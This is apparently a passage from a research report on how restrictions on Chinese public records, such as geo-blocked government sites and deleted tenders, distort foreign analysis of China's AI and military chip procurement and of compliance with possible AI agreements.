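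The newspaper relied on unnamed people and presented the studies as only part of the reason. Schneider and Zhang (2023) quote its description of the database limits as part of a wider campaign to control narratives about China. The timing fits this broader explanation, since Wind had already been asked to limit overseas access in September 2022, according to The China Project's *Open-Source Intelligence in Crisis*. *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas, 2025) reports that Chinese officials have also stopped publishing hundreds of data series, including figures on cremations and soy sauce production. The think-tank studies may have led China to close particular databases sooner, but it would probably have restricted some of them anyway.

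Victor reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China told data providers to restrict overseas access to procurement documents, company registrations, patents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. Many tenders can still be read from abroad, perhaps because buyers also publish them on their own websites.

### How harmless documents become secret

Chinese officials argue that documents harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. In 2018 the website of the National Administration of State Secrets Protection carried an article arguing that big data blurs the line between confidential and non-confidential information. It discussed foreign intelligence services, armed forces and Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public sources.

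The argument soon appeared in official policy. In 2022 the State Council told government bodies to prevent leaks "caused by data aggregation" when publishing online. In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other party and government bodies repeated the concern in joint regulations. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign spies were paying people in China to photograph military and technology exhibitions. According to Global Times, the ministry reasoned that scattered public information can reveal "sensitive core secrets" when systematically collected and analyzed.

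The study of the reactor near Leshan shows that the officials have a point. But nobody can know in advance which harmless document will matter later, so an official who takes the argument seriously has a reason to withhold almost anything.

China still needs to publish rules that companies must follow and information that helps expose corruption. Blocking foreign readers partly avoids the conflict between this need and secrecy, because people in China can keep reading the documents.

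Other countries also block foreign visitors from government websites. A 2020 study by Censored Planet, a research group at the University of Michigan, found that some American government and military websites blocked users in mainland China and Hong Kong. Russia began blocking foreign access to many government sites in 2022, when attackers were flooding them with traffic. Blocking foreign visitors is therefore poor evidence that a website contains anything secret.

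### A test of 13,508 government websites

China's Great Firewall stops people inside the country from reading many foreign websites. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, looked for restrictions in the other direction. In November 2025, he tested all 13,508 Chinese government websites listed in an official register from 13 places outside mainland China and, for comparison, from Shanghai.

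Brussee sent his requests through home internet connections because a website might wrongly treat requests from a data centre as spam. He allowed each site three attempts of up to 15 seconds.

| Where the request came from | Share of sites that loaded |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | 91.3% |
| Hong Kong | 66.4% |
| Taiwan | 64.9% |
| South Africa | 49.7% |
| Netherlands | 46.7% |

The other nine countries had results between those of South Africa and the Netherlands, so more than half of the sites failed to load outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But nearly 9% also failed in Shanghai, because they were broken or rejected automated requests. The failure rate for most foreign readers was therefore a little over 40 percentage points higher than in Shanghai.

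Only a minority of these failures were clearly deliberate. In the most common form of geo-blocking, which affected 5.5% to 7% of sites, the website's server refused requests because of where they came from. Another 2.8% used the domain name system, the internet's address book, to keep foreign computers from finding them. A few used less obvious methods. The city of Shaoyang, for example, sent foreign visitors to servers outside China that returned only an error message.

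Requests from the United States met one of the two main kinds of block at 1,125 sites (8.3%). Brussee puts the upper limit at 1,420 sites (10.5%), because some sites that timed out may also have blocks that his requests never reached.

Even 10.5% may be too low. Brussee appears to have assumed that 5.6% of the timed-out sites would refuse American requests, but 5.6% is the refusal rate across all 13,508 sites. Among the sites whose servers his requests reached, nearly 10% refused. If the timed-out sites blocked at that rate, the total would be about 12%.

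Time-outs were much more common than blocks, affecting 38% to 40% of sites. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It reached China quickly, then passed back and forth between Chinese data centres until it failed. Time-outs were most frequent on local government websites and in areas far from the main international connections in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. A deliberate policy would more likely have focused on important ministries or politically sensitive regions, but Xinjiang and Tibet had relatively few time-outs.

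Poor networks are therefore the best explanation for most time-outs, though politics may contribute. Inspection by the Great Firewall could slow traffic across the border, but nobody has shown that it does. Officials also have little reason to improve foreign connections, because central inspectors require government sites to load within 15 seconds but do not require tests from abroad.

MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* reports an earlier test of 517 of the most visited government-affiliated websites, which found geo-blocking on 3%. Brussee tested every government site, not just the most popular ones, so the higher figure in 2025 does not prove that geo-blocking grew rapidly.

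His results also do not show what share of AI tenders foreigners can read. The official register covers national, provincial and local government bodies, but many of the best-known chip purchases appeared on university websites. Documents may have disappeared from sites that still load, and copies may exist elsewhere when the original site does not load.

### Scattered decisions or a central plan?

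Brussee argues that local and national bodies decide for themselves whether to block foreign visitors to their websites, under pressure from Beijing to avoid leaks. He found no public law or policy that mentions geo-blocking. Central guidelines require government websites to take "necessary measures" against attacks and intrusions but leave most technical choices to the bodies that run the sites.

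Blocking foreign visitors may look to officials like a low-risk precaution. The State Council's office inspects government websites every year, and a leak of state secrets or "serious negative opinion" about a site means automatic failure. The results count towards officials' performance reviews, and the inspection rules do not penalise a site for being unavailable abroad.

The uneven pattern of blocks supports this explanation. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign readers since October 2022, and Brussee found server blocks on at least 51 of its government's web addresses. Henan had 41 and Hainan 16, while most provinces blocked little. Jiangxi blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and later reopened them, although five of its cities kept their blocks. The national legislature blocked most foreign visitors to its website for three days in May 2024.

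Provinces often provide the technical systems that lower levels of government use, which explains why many cities in Anhui and Henan block foreigners too. The websites of Anhui, the legislature and the Supreme People's Court displayed the same unusual error message. Brussee thinks this is more likely to be the result of similar service providers than of central coordination.

Brussee acknowledges that his evidence is circumstantial. Anhui began blocking consistently a few months after the State Council's 2022 instruction on data aggregation, but he cannot show that the instruction caused the blocking. There could also be a secret central plan, which Beijing would be unlikely to announce. But such a plan would not easily explain why neighbouring provinces behave so differently or why some bodies reverse their decisions.

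Scattered decisions to block foreign readers leave uneven gaps in the evidence. A researcher who compared local AI projects using government websites might find few in Anhui, even though its capital, Hefei, is home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The low number could reflect Anhui's website policy more than its investment in AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording which sites failed to load, instead of assuming those sites had no relevant documents.

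### Different restrictions, different gaps

Geo-blocking is only one way in which foreign readers lose information, and each kind of restriction distorts a study differently.

| Restriction | Who can still read the record | Effect on a study |
|---|---|---|
| Geo-blocking | People connecting from mainland China, and sometimes Hong Kong or Taiwan | Particular places disappear from the sample |
| Real-name registration | People with a Chinese phone number linked to their identity | Foreign readers cannot easily check a company's details |
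| Cancelled licence | Subscribers who still have a licence | A whole type of source ends on a particular date |
| Deletion | People who saved a copy | Older events become harder to find and count |
| Redaction | Everyone, but with details missing | Analysts can count the record but may not know what it concerns |

Government websites cannot easily require phone registration, because they have to serve citizens who lack a phone or struggle with technology. Brussee suggests this leaves geo-blocking as their main option. Operators of private databases can require registration or refuse to renew a licence.

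A cancelled licence is fairly easy to spot, since the subscriber receives a notice or finds that a service no longer works. Deletion is harder to detect. MERICS checked 3,863 links to documents that party and state bodies had published in 2021, and 78% still worked by July 2023. Most of the missing documents were on sites that had changed or become inaccessible. Website owners had actively removed only 2%, and some of these documents may have been available elsewhere.

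Some redactions happen after publication. After foreign researchers used population data from Xinjiang as evidence of possible human rights violations, at least three local governments, in Hotan, Hami and Tacheng, took down reports containing the data and later reposted them without the sensitive sections. A reader who had not seen the originals would have had no obvious sign that anything was missing.

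Other documents are vague from the start. In July 2026 the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha sought a security assessment of "a certain imaging detection system" (某成像探测系统). The document does not identify the system or mention AI, so an analyst cannot tell whether it belongs in a study of military AI. Yet it lists the required tests in detail, from code audits to simulated attacks, and the university also asks the supplier to help prepare for a design-approval review. This suggests that the system was at a late stage of development.

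Pressure to keep secrets also affects the companies that handle tenders. South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reports that the PLA disqualified an agency that managed purchases for its Strategic Support Force. The agency had sent information by email and WeChat and stored confidential documents on unprotected computers. The case concerned poor security rather than public notices, but it gives other agencies a reason to be careful about what they publish.

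Some information is never published. China's science ministry did not release its five-year plan for science and innovation, due in 2022. Analysts might then give too much weight to the plans that remain public. MERICS warns that the open record is becoming more "curated", so readers have to consider why a document is still available as well as its contents.

### Legal risks for people in China

The restrictions can endanger people in China who help foreign researchers. In April 2023 China revised its counter-espionage law to cover all documents, data, materials and articles related to national security, which the law does not define. Victor Shih of the University of California San Diego told The China Project that even using publicly available information could therefore count as a violation.

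The authorities were already investigating foreign research companies. In March 2023 they detained all five local staff of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm. They also questioned employees of Bain and visited the Shanghai office of Capvision, both consultancies. The Ministry of State Security later published ten grounds on which it might question people, including violations of the revised law. According to the South China Morning Post's *‘10 cups of tea’*, the ministry may order foreigners who break the law to leave the country, a lighter outcome that Chinese citizens cannot count on.

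A foreign analyst could ask someone in China to download a blocked document. Skip Schiphorst, who teaches Chinese online research, told The China Project that such go-betweens already operate in several countries. He warned that the authorities might regard the person in China as breaking the law, even if the foreign client faced no consequences. Buying database access or documents on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, creates a similar danger for the seller. The buyer may also be unable to tell whether a document is genuine.

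This risk makes studies harder to check. Researchers who explain exactly how they got a document may identify the person who provided it, but if they leave out the explanation, readers cannot judge whether that person selected or changed the material. Analysts also cannot safely phone a supplier's employee to ask whether Nvidia chips arrived, although an honest answer might settle the question when the award notice does not.

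### How missing records create false trends

Closing a source to foreign readers can make growth look like decline. In an invented example, Chinese buyers make 100 purchases of AI equipment in one year and 150 in the next. Foreign analysts can see 80% of the purchases in the first year but only 40% in the second, so their count falls from 80 to 60.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
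| True purchases | 100 | 150 | Up 50% |
| Share visible abroad | 80% | 40% | Down by half |
| Purchases counted | 80 | 60 | Down 25% |

The number of purchases analysts count is the true number multiplied by the share they can see. With 150 purchases in the second year, the count would rise only if that share stayed above about 53%. An analyst who did not know that sources had closed might conclude from a falling count that export controls were working or that China had lost interest in AI.

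If analysts knew the visible share, they could correct the count by dividing 60 by 0.4, which gives 150. Usually they have to guess the share. If it could be anywhere from 30% to 80% in the second year, the true number of purchases could be between 75 and 200, or from a quarter fewer than the first year's 100 to twice as many.

Deletion of old notices can make purchasing appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose there are 100 purchases every year, and 22% of each year's notices disappear in the two years after it ends, the same proportion as the broken links in MERICS's sample. Someone who searches at the end of a year would find all 100 notices from that year but only 78 from two years earlier, an apparent rise of 28%. To avoid this, researchers need to collect each year's notices about the same length of time after that year ends.

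Analysts can sometimes estimate how much is missing. The State Council numbers its policy documents serially, so if numbers 5 and 7 are public but 6 is not, number 6 was probably issued but not published. MERICS used these gaps to calculate that the share of State Council documents made public fell from 88% in 2015 to 68% in 2022. Even if the government had issued the same number of documents in both years, a count of public documents would have fallen by 23%.

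Missing documents may also affect MERICS's separate finding that 9% of party and state documents mentioned AI in 2024. The share of science and innovation documents made public began to fall after 2017. If documents about AI are more likely than others to be missing, the true figure is higher than 9%.

Serial numbers are less helpful for tenders. The defence university's document has the project number 2026-YKDZKX-F9047, but other buyers may number their projects differently. A missing number might belong to a cancelled project, a secret one or an ordinary purchase posted on another website.

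Another option is to count only buyers whose websites stayed open throughout the period, so that a buyer whose site was newly blocked isn't mistaken for one that stopped buying. But the count may not represent the buyers that closed their sites, especially if they closed them because their purchases had become more sensitive.

### Can readers check the findings?

CSET made its 2021 study of military AI contracts fairly easy to check. Its *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* is a public, partly redacted dataset of the study's 343 contracts, with details such as each contract's title. Readers can judge for themselves whether a contract concerns AI and repeat some of the calculations, but they cannot use the dataset to find AI contracts that CSET missed, because it does not include the thousands of contracts that CSET rejected.

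The 2026 study of the PLA's requests is much harder to check, because Probasco and colleagues do not cite the individual documents, which are now offline. They quote some requests, but only in English, so a reader cannot search for the exact Chinese wording.

If the researchers misunderstood a request, an outsider has little chance of noticing. The findings may still be correct, but the vivid examples, such as the system for controlling more than 80 aircraft, need the most caution because each may depend on a single document.

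Other organisations fall between these two approaches:

| Source | What readers can examine freely | What they have to ask or pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Brussee | The full list of websites and the testing method | The result for each website |
| C4ADS | A summary and selected examples | The contracts behind them |
| WireScreen and Datenna | Published findings | The companies' databases |

Researchers who share their files on request can protect sensitive material while letting other specialists check it. But they decide who gets access, and their organisation may shut down or lose the files. Paid databases have similar problems, and subscribers may see only the company's processed version of a record, not the original.

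Closing Qichacha to foreign readers has also made some older research harder to verify. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited Qichacha data in reports on China's space capabilities and social credit system. Readers without a Chinese phone number may no longer be able to check those citations, and those with access may find that the ownership details have changed since the reports were written.

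Newer websites replace some of what foreign readers have lost. D.J. Bobbs, an analyst at C4ADS, said in 2023 that other company databases had appeared with the same names, shareholders and unified social credit codes. He suspected that some had copied their records from Qichacha before it closed. If so, two databases may agree only because they contain the same copied entry, and both may be out of date. Analysts should look for a filing or an official registry entry before treating a match as confirmation.

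### Publishing a source may close it

Analysts have to decide how openly to cite documents that the Chinese authorities could remove. Victor reports that other China specialists criticised two Washington think tanks in 2023 for citing public sources that Beijing then restricted. The think tanks gained attention for their studies, but scholars in unrelated fields also lost access to useful material.

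Victor suggests that the US government consider protecting fragile public sources as it does secret ones. He acknowledges the competing view of Michael Studeman, a former naval intelligence commander, that the government should quickly publicise evidence of harmful Chinese activities. Public documents are easier to release than classified ones, but officials may underestimate what they lose if a source closes.

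Few of the scholars Victor describes want to change normal citation rules. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that someone would eventually use any open data, so researchers should not hold back. This is a good argument for publishing an important finding, but a weaker one for printing every web address immediately. A headline that draws official attention to a website could lead officials to close it months or years earlier.

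If the documents CSET leaves uncited are already offline, hiding their addresses cannot keep them available. It might still protect similar documents, the collection method or people named in the files, but readers have to trust CSET's judgement that these benefits justify the secrecy.

CSET and CNAS both argued that the closures could make foreign assessments of China worse. CSET warned that analysts might rely on hearsay and exaggerate China's technical progress, and CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues that less information makes both countries less safe. The think tanks had an interest in keeping their sources open, but the concern is reasonable, because analysts who cannot see that the PLA's requests are mostly small and experimental may imagine a much larger effort.

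As a compromise, researchers could publish the finding with enough of the original Chinese to support it, and give the full document to an independent archive. The archive could let qualified readers inspect it immediately and release it publicly later. Researchers would still need to remove personal details that could endanger someone.

### Saving documents before they disappear

Archiving works best if researchers save a document when they first find it. A useful copy includes the attachments, the web address, the date and the full Chinese text. Screenshots are easier to edit and may leave out the technical requirements. A copy in an independent archive is better evidence than one on the researcher's own computer, because the researcher cannot secretly alter it.

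Public archives have trouble with blocked websites too. Brussee used the Wayback Machine, an American archive of web pages, to establish that Anhui had blocked foreign visitors since October 2022. Its records could show this because the archive itself had been blocked. If Anhui deletes a document it published after that date, the Wayback Machine may have no copy.

Researchers who keep a document private can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If they release the document later, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches. A match shows that the file has not changed since they published the hash, but it does not prove that the Chinese document was genuine in the first place.

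Victor also recommends saving printed books and journals, and combining the collections of universities, companies and government agencies. These collections would be more useful if they included ordinary documents as well as striking ones. An archive of tenders that mention Nvidia could preserve evidence of a particular purchase, but it could not show what share of all tenders had disappeared. To measure that, researchers would need to save a random sample of tenders every month and check later how much of it was still online.

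## How do analysts misread the record?

Analysts can misread a document even when they have a complete copy and a good translation. They may assume secret purchases resemble public ones, repeat a number without its conditions, or mistake a research project for a system in use. These errors are harder to notice when they support the answer an analyst wants.

### Public tenders are not a fair sample

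The PLA uses public requests partly to find new suppliers, and it keeps classified purchases off the open sites. Companies new to defence work therefore look more important in public tenders than they probably are in military purchasing as a whole. The difference can be very large. Suppose the PLA spends 100 million yuan on AI, but only 20 million of it through public tenders. If new companies won all of the public tenders and nothing else, they would receive 100 percent of the spending in the public record but only 20 percent of the total.

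| | Spending (yuan) | New companies' share | New companies' income (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20 million | 75% | 15 million |
| Hidden | 80 million | 5% | 4 million |
| Total | 100 million | 19% | 19 million |

An analyst who saw only the public tenders would conclude that new companies received 75% of the money, about four times their true share.

New companies' true share of spending is *va* + (1 − *v*)*h*, where *v* is the visible share of spending, *a* is the new companies' share of the visible part and *h* is their share of the hidden part. Analysts can measure only *a* from tenders. If *a* is 75%, even an analyst who knew that *v* was 20% could place the true share only between 15%, if new companies won no hidden work, and 95%, if they won all of it. Collecting more public tenders would not narrow that range.

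Analysts can still work out what a claim requires. In this example, new companies would receive most of the money only if they won at least 44% of the hidden spending. That seems unlikely for the PLA, because state-owned companies still face little competition for major weapons systems, as McFaul and colleagues note.

Within the public record, a vendor group's share also depends on whether analysts count suppliers or money. Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the suppliers that McFaul and colleagues sorted into groups, but they won only about 26% of the money in those suppliers' contracts with published prices. Analysts will prefer the figure that supports their view on whether private companies are transforming the PLA.

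McFaul and colleagues write that the PLA "significantly expanded its procurement" of AI during 2023 and 2024, although they warn that notices are missing from early 2023. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the PLA published more AI award notices in the last eight months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023.

### What $5.576 million paid for

In a December 2024 paper on its V3 model, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost $5.576 million. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, as heise online's *DeepSeek* explains. DeepSeek warned that the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

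Many people repeated the figure of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek V3 as the cost of the model, although it covers only the final training run. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives it as the cost of training V3 and describes it as one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. That comparison is fair only if the other models' figures also cover only the final run.

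The number itself is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about a third of an H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, a normal rate for a large training run. Outsiders can check the model's size from its published weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek about the amount of text.

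DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s. Damingcheng's venture spent roughly 400,000 yuan per chip on its own H800 cluster. At that price, buying 2,048 chips would cost about 820 million yuan ($115 million), or 20 times the famous figure for renting them for one run. Neither sum includes researchers' salaries or failed experiments.

Even people who tried to correct the mistake could be unclear about who had made it. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described the cited numbers as "not yet true". He later added a note that he mostly meant the public reaction, because DeepSeek had said openly that its figure was incomplete.

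Claims about DeepSeek's total stock of chips are much harder to check than its training cost, which a reader can recalculate from the published hours and price. heise online reported that the company was said to have access to tens of thousands of AI chips, including H100s that the United States had banned from sale to China. This does not contradict the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's paper, since a company can own many more chips than it uses for one training run. The published hours and price don't reveal the company's total holdings, and because DeepSeek is private, it does not have to publish accounts that would show how many chips it has.

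"Access" is also broader than "ownership". It could include H100s that DeepSeek rented in another country, which the export controls largely allowed at the time. An analyst who changes "said to have access to" to "owns" implies smuggling without any new evidence. Analysts can best avoid both mistakes by copying a number together with what it covers, what it leaves out and who calculated it.

### How a research paper became a military system

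ChatBIT, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama model, first appeared in a Chinese defence journal. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) explained that existing language models invented too many facts for direct use in military intelligence work. The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, that is, to train the existing model further for a particular purpose. Two of the six authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

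The researchers compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, and reported that ChatBIT did better on every measure. Those measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases in an answer match a reference text. A model can improve its score by learning the expected phrasing, even if it gets facts wrong. Vicuna-13B was also a weak baseline, since it was more than a year old and had cost around $300 to train.

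Reports on ChatBIT soon included a figure of 90% that came from a different test of a different model. The Vicuna Team (2023) had asked GPT-4 to judge Vicuna's answers against those of other chatbots, and called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". The Jamestown Foundation study *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) changed the figure's meaning. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* changed its meaning again.

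| Source | What the 90% described |
|---|---|
| The Vicuna Team | Vicuna's quality compared with ChatGPT's, as judged by GPT-4 |
| Cheung | Vicuna's alleged performance compared with GPT-4's |
| Pomfret and Pang | The ability of "some other AI models", which ChatBIT outperformed, compared with "ChatGPT-4" |
| Tom's Hardware | ChatBIT's own alleged performance compared with GPT-4's |

GPT-4 was probably mentioned because the original test used it as the judge. The Tom's Hardware headline presented a small research model as nearly equal to GPT-4, which was then one of the world's best models.

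The evidence that anyone used ChatBIT is just as weak. According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers did not say whether it had entered service, and they described strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as future uses. Fortune (2024) also noted that it was unclear whether anyone was using it.

Some of the claims in Cheung's study go beyond its evidence. A heading describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but the text below it describes studies and a simulation. Cheung also relays the researchers' view that their results show ChatBIT is ready for military use. One of their examples is a correct answer to a question about the US Army Research Laboratory, but that information is available in an encyclopedia. Cheung concludes that the adapted models are improving China's defence capabilities, but that conclusion would require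 evidence that the armed forces use them.

RSIS (July 2025), a research school in Singapore, described ChatBIT as a model that PLA-affiliated researchers had "unveiled" to support military operations. This is accurate about the researchers' aims, but "unveiled" sounds like the launch of a finished product. Like Pomfret and Pang, RSIS names Llama 2 as the base model, but the Chinese paper's abstract names the original LLaMA. The shared discrepancy suggests that RSIS may have relied on press coverage.

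Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its rules. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. In a statement quoted by Fortune, Meta argued that one outdated version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology and releasing its own open models.

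Pineau was right to doubt that ChatBIT had achieved much, but her comparison is misleading because the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, which takes far less data than training one from scratch. Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations. Meta's point about Chinese alternatives has held up better, given how often DeepSeek appears in later PLA tenders, though it is also a convenient argument for a company that wanted to keep releasing its models. Montgomery's statement about the rules does not show that Meta could enforce them, since anyone could download the model.

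More careful wording can prevent this drift. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, separates three claims about the PLA and generative AI: the PLA has shown interest in using the technology for intelligence, has designed systems, and has "likely procured" some. The word "likely" shows that the evidence for buying is weaker than the evidence for designing, and neither amounts to regular use.

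### Boasts, disguises and possible forgeries

Military work can attract investors and further contracts, so Chinese companies have good reasons to exaggerate it. Beijing Magicode advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training and war games. McFaul and colleagues found that the company had won three AI contracts. These support its claim to be a military supplier but don't show that the PLA uses its software as widely as it says.

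Award notices sometimes confirm more of what a company advertises. The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, part of a state-owned electronics group, promotes systems that combine data and help commanders make decisions. Its five contracts were for closely related work, including a $5.1 million system for collecting and using large amounts of data. Although the institute wrote its own product descriptions, the contracts show that the buyer was willing to pay for this kind of work.

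Officials exaggerate, especially when a data centre prospectus might attract investment. Specialists may instead understate China's abilities, as some of the military researchers in Bresnick's study of Chinese journals may have done to win funding. Analysts should therefore not assume that every Chinese source inflates them.

There is also evidence of deliberate concealment. Costello's WireScreen study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), found that procurement records "frequently disguised" American chips inside servers from Chinese brands. Costello told The New York Times that the PLA had also used new kinds of intermediary, including shell companies, to hide its role.

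A unit that buys a Chinese-brand server or uses an intermediary may not be trying to mislead foreign analysts. The server can help the unit satisfy rules that favour domestic products, and the intermediary can hide the unit from a supplier that wants to avoid sanctions.

Planting a false tender to mislead foreign readers would be a different kind of deception, and none of the cases above involves it. That is weak evidence that no forgeries exist, because the investigators were looking for chips and suppliers, and a well-made fake would look like any other notice.

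An army unit could easily publish a false request, although real companies might waste time bidding for it. Faking a whole purchase would be harder, because it would require an award to a registered company, a contract and perhaps entries in that company's audited accounts. Analysts should therefore be most suspicious of a dramatic request that has no later documents and is unrelated to the buyer's usual work. They should also ask who benefits if foreigners believe it. A fake request for an advanced weapon might deter an enemy, but one for two chips for a management school would achieve very little.

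### The same records, opposite conclusions

WireScreen's study of PLA chip procurement shows how much an interpretation can depend on the interpreter. Costello told The New York Times that the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said they showed an effort "to smuggle and steal" that technology.

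Nvidia drew nearly the opposite conclusion, with its spokesman arguing that the small number of chips requested suggested that the PLA relied at least partly on Chinese suppliers. But small public orders don't show that, because the PLA could also buy chips in secret or rent them. The evidence best supports the more cautious reading in The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, that the PLA sought the chips but may not have received them.

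Headlines can omit doubt about whether a purchase was delivered. The headline *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* uses the word "obtained", but Thubron writes in the article that the findings do not prove every attempted purchase succeeded.

Data companies have disagreed about the effect of the 2022 controls. Datenna found no significant decrease in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked organisations were acquiring afterwards, while WireScreen concluded that the controls had caused "real friction". They may disagree because buyers try again when a tender fails. Costello gave the example of the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute that had to relist some unsuccessful bids in another form. Two notices for the same undelivered chips could make demand look steady, or even higher, while the controls were working.

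Both companies sell the kind of data they used. WireScreen's announcement describes the PLA's methods of evasion as "the intelligence value" of the study and ends by describing the company's platform. A company that sells tools for tracing hidden suppliers benefits when readers believe such suppliers are widespread, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick made a policy argument in an article published shortly before a House committee was due to discuss bills to tighten the chip controls. They warned that inaction risked "far graver consequences" than the costs to industry. But they didn't know how many American chips the PLA uses, so they could not estimate how much tighter controls would achieve.

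A concession that weakens an author's own case deserves extra attention. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues for strict controls but accepts that several military uses of AI, particularly image recognition, may not need advanced chips. He describes the controls as a way to delay China rather than stop it, and finds no indication that American companies are supplying the PLA directly.

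Bresnick and Nvidia also compare Chinese chip production with different quantities. He cites a report that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors will produce. Nvidia compares Chinese production with the military's needs, which are much smaller, so both could be right. Bresnick's figure matters more for China's commercial developers.

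Nvidia has the most direct financial interest, because it wants to sell chips in China. In 2025 Business Insider found PLA requests for its products, and the company replied that buying "a handful of older products" to test American competition was not a security concern. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three requests for at least eight H20 chips to run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 model. Eight ordinary H20s have 768 GB of memory, slightly more than the roughly 671 GB the model needs at one byte per parameter, so the buyers probably wanted to run the model and not just study the chips.

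The New York Times raised the possibility that some military buyers wanted to test Nvidia's chips for weaknesses or copy them. A request may also not lead to a purchase. The PLA, for example, withdrew a request for an Nvidia computing module for a robotic dog.

### Four checks for a claim

Northwestern Polytechnical University's 2026 purchase notices are a useful case for testing whether such records can prove that the Chinese military depends on smuggled Nvidia chips. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports on the October notice for two H200s and a 4 September notice showing that the university's cybersecurity school bought two more for 796,000 yuan.

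| Check | What to ask | Result for the university's H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of purchase | Does the record show a request, an award or a delivery? | The notices name chosen purchases, but no public acceptance record confirms delivery. |
| Denominator | What is the number a share of? | The university sought four chips, but its total computing power is unknown, so they cannot show dependence. |
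| Rival explanation | What else could have produced this record? | A licensed sale is very unlikely because of the Entity List. Civilian research is possible, especially at a management school. |
| Second independent source | Does another source have separate evidence? | Reuters and AFP both read the October notice, so their reports are not independent evidence of that purchase. |

Analysts can mistake repeated coverage for independent confirmation because news spreads quickly. The articles in The New York Times, TechSpot and Tom's Hardware about the PLA's chips all depend on WireScreen's study, so they count as one source. The September notice reported by AFP adds evidence because it records a separate purchase by a different school. But it came from the same university, and neither notice was still accessible when AFP reported on them. A supplier's invoice or a signed acceptance record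 would be better confirmation.

Reuters and AFP converted the same October price of 874,700 yuan into different dollar amounts, $123,000 and $131,200. An analyst comparing only the dollar figures might mistake them for two purchases.

The original claim fails the first two checks. The notices support a more limited claim, that in autumn 2026 two schools at a blacklisted university with close military ties chose to buy four H200s, almost certainly without an American licence.

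## What could this monitoring add to the verification of an AI agreement?

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments have little reason to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. Most agreements that researchers have proposed would restrict large training runs and the data centres they require, and some would also restrict research or military uses. Chinese public records would help most with finding undeclared data centres.

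### Would public records show a breach?

A limit on training usually caps the number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Only four set a specific limit. One would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷.

Which purchases matter depends on the limit. The table shows how long three groups of chips found in Chinese records would take to reach each limit, under the assumptions used earlier for Inner Mongolia.

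| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 56 that C4ADS found in university contracts | 17 months | 14 years | 1,400 years |
| 5,000 planned in Inner Mongolia | 6 days | 58 days | 16 years |
| About 80,500 planned in Yiwu | 9 hours | 4 days | 1 year |

Analysts could concentrate on a few very large sites if the agreement set the highest limit. But a few dozen chips in one place could exceed the lowest limit in less than two years, so enforcing that limit would require analysts to notice purchases as small as a university's.

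Purchase records show only what a site could do. A company that already has the chips can start a training run without publishing anything. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states cannot reliably learn the details of computing in a rival's data centres without the rival's cooperation. Outsiders might discover a breach later from the developer's own publications. DeepSeek's paper on V3, for example, implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, above the lowest limit. But a developer that knew it was breaking an agreement would be unlikely to publish such figures.

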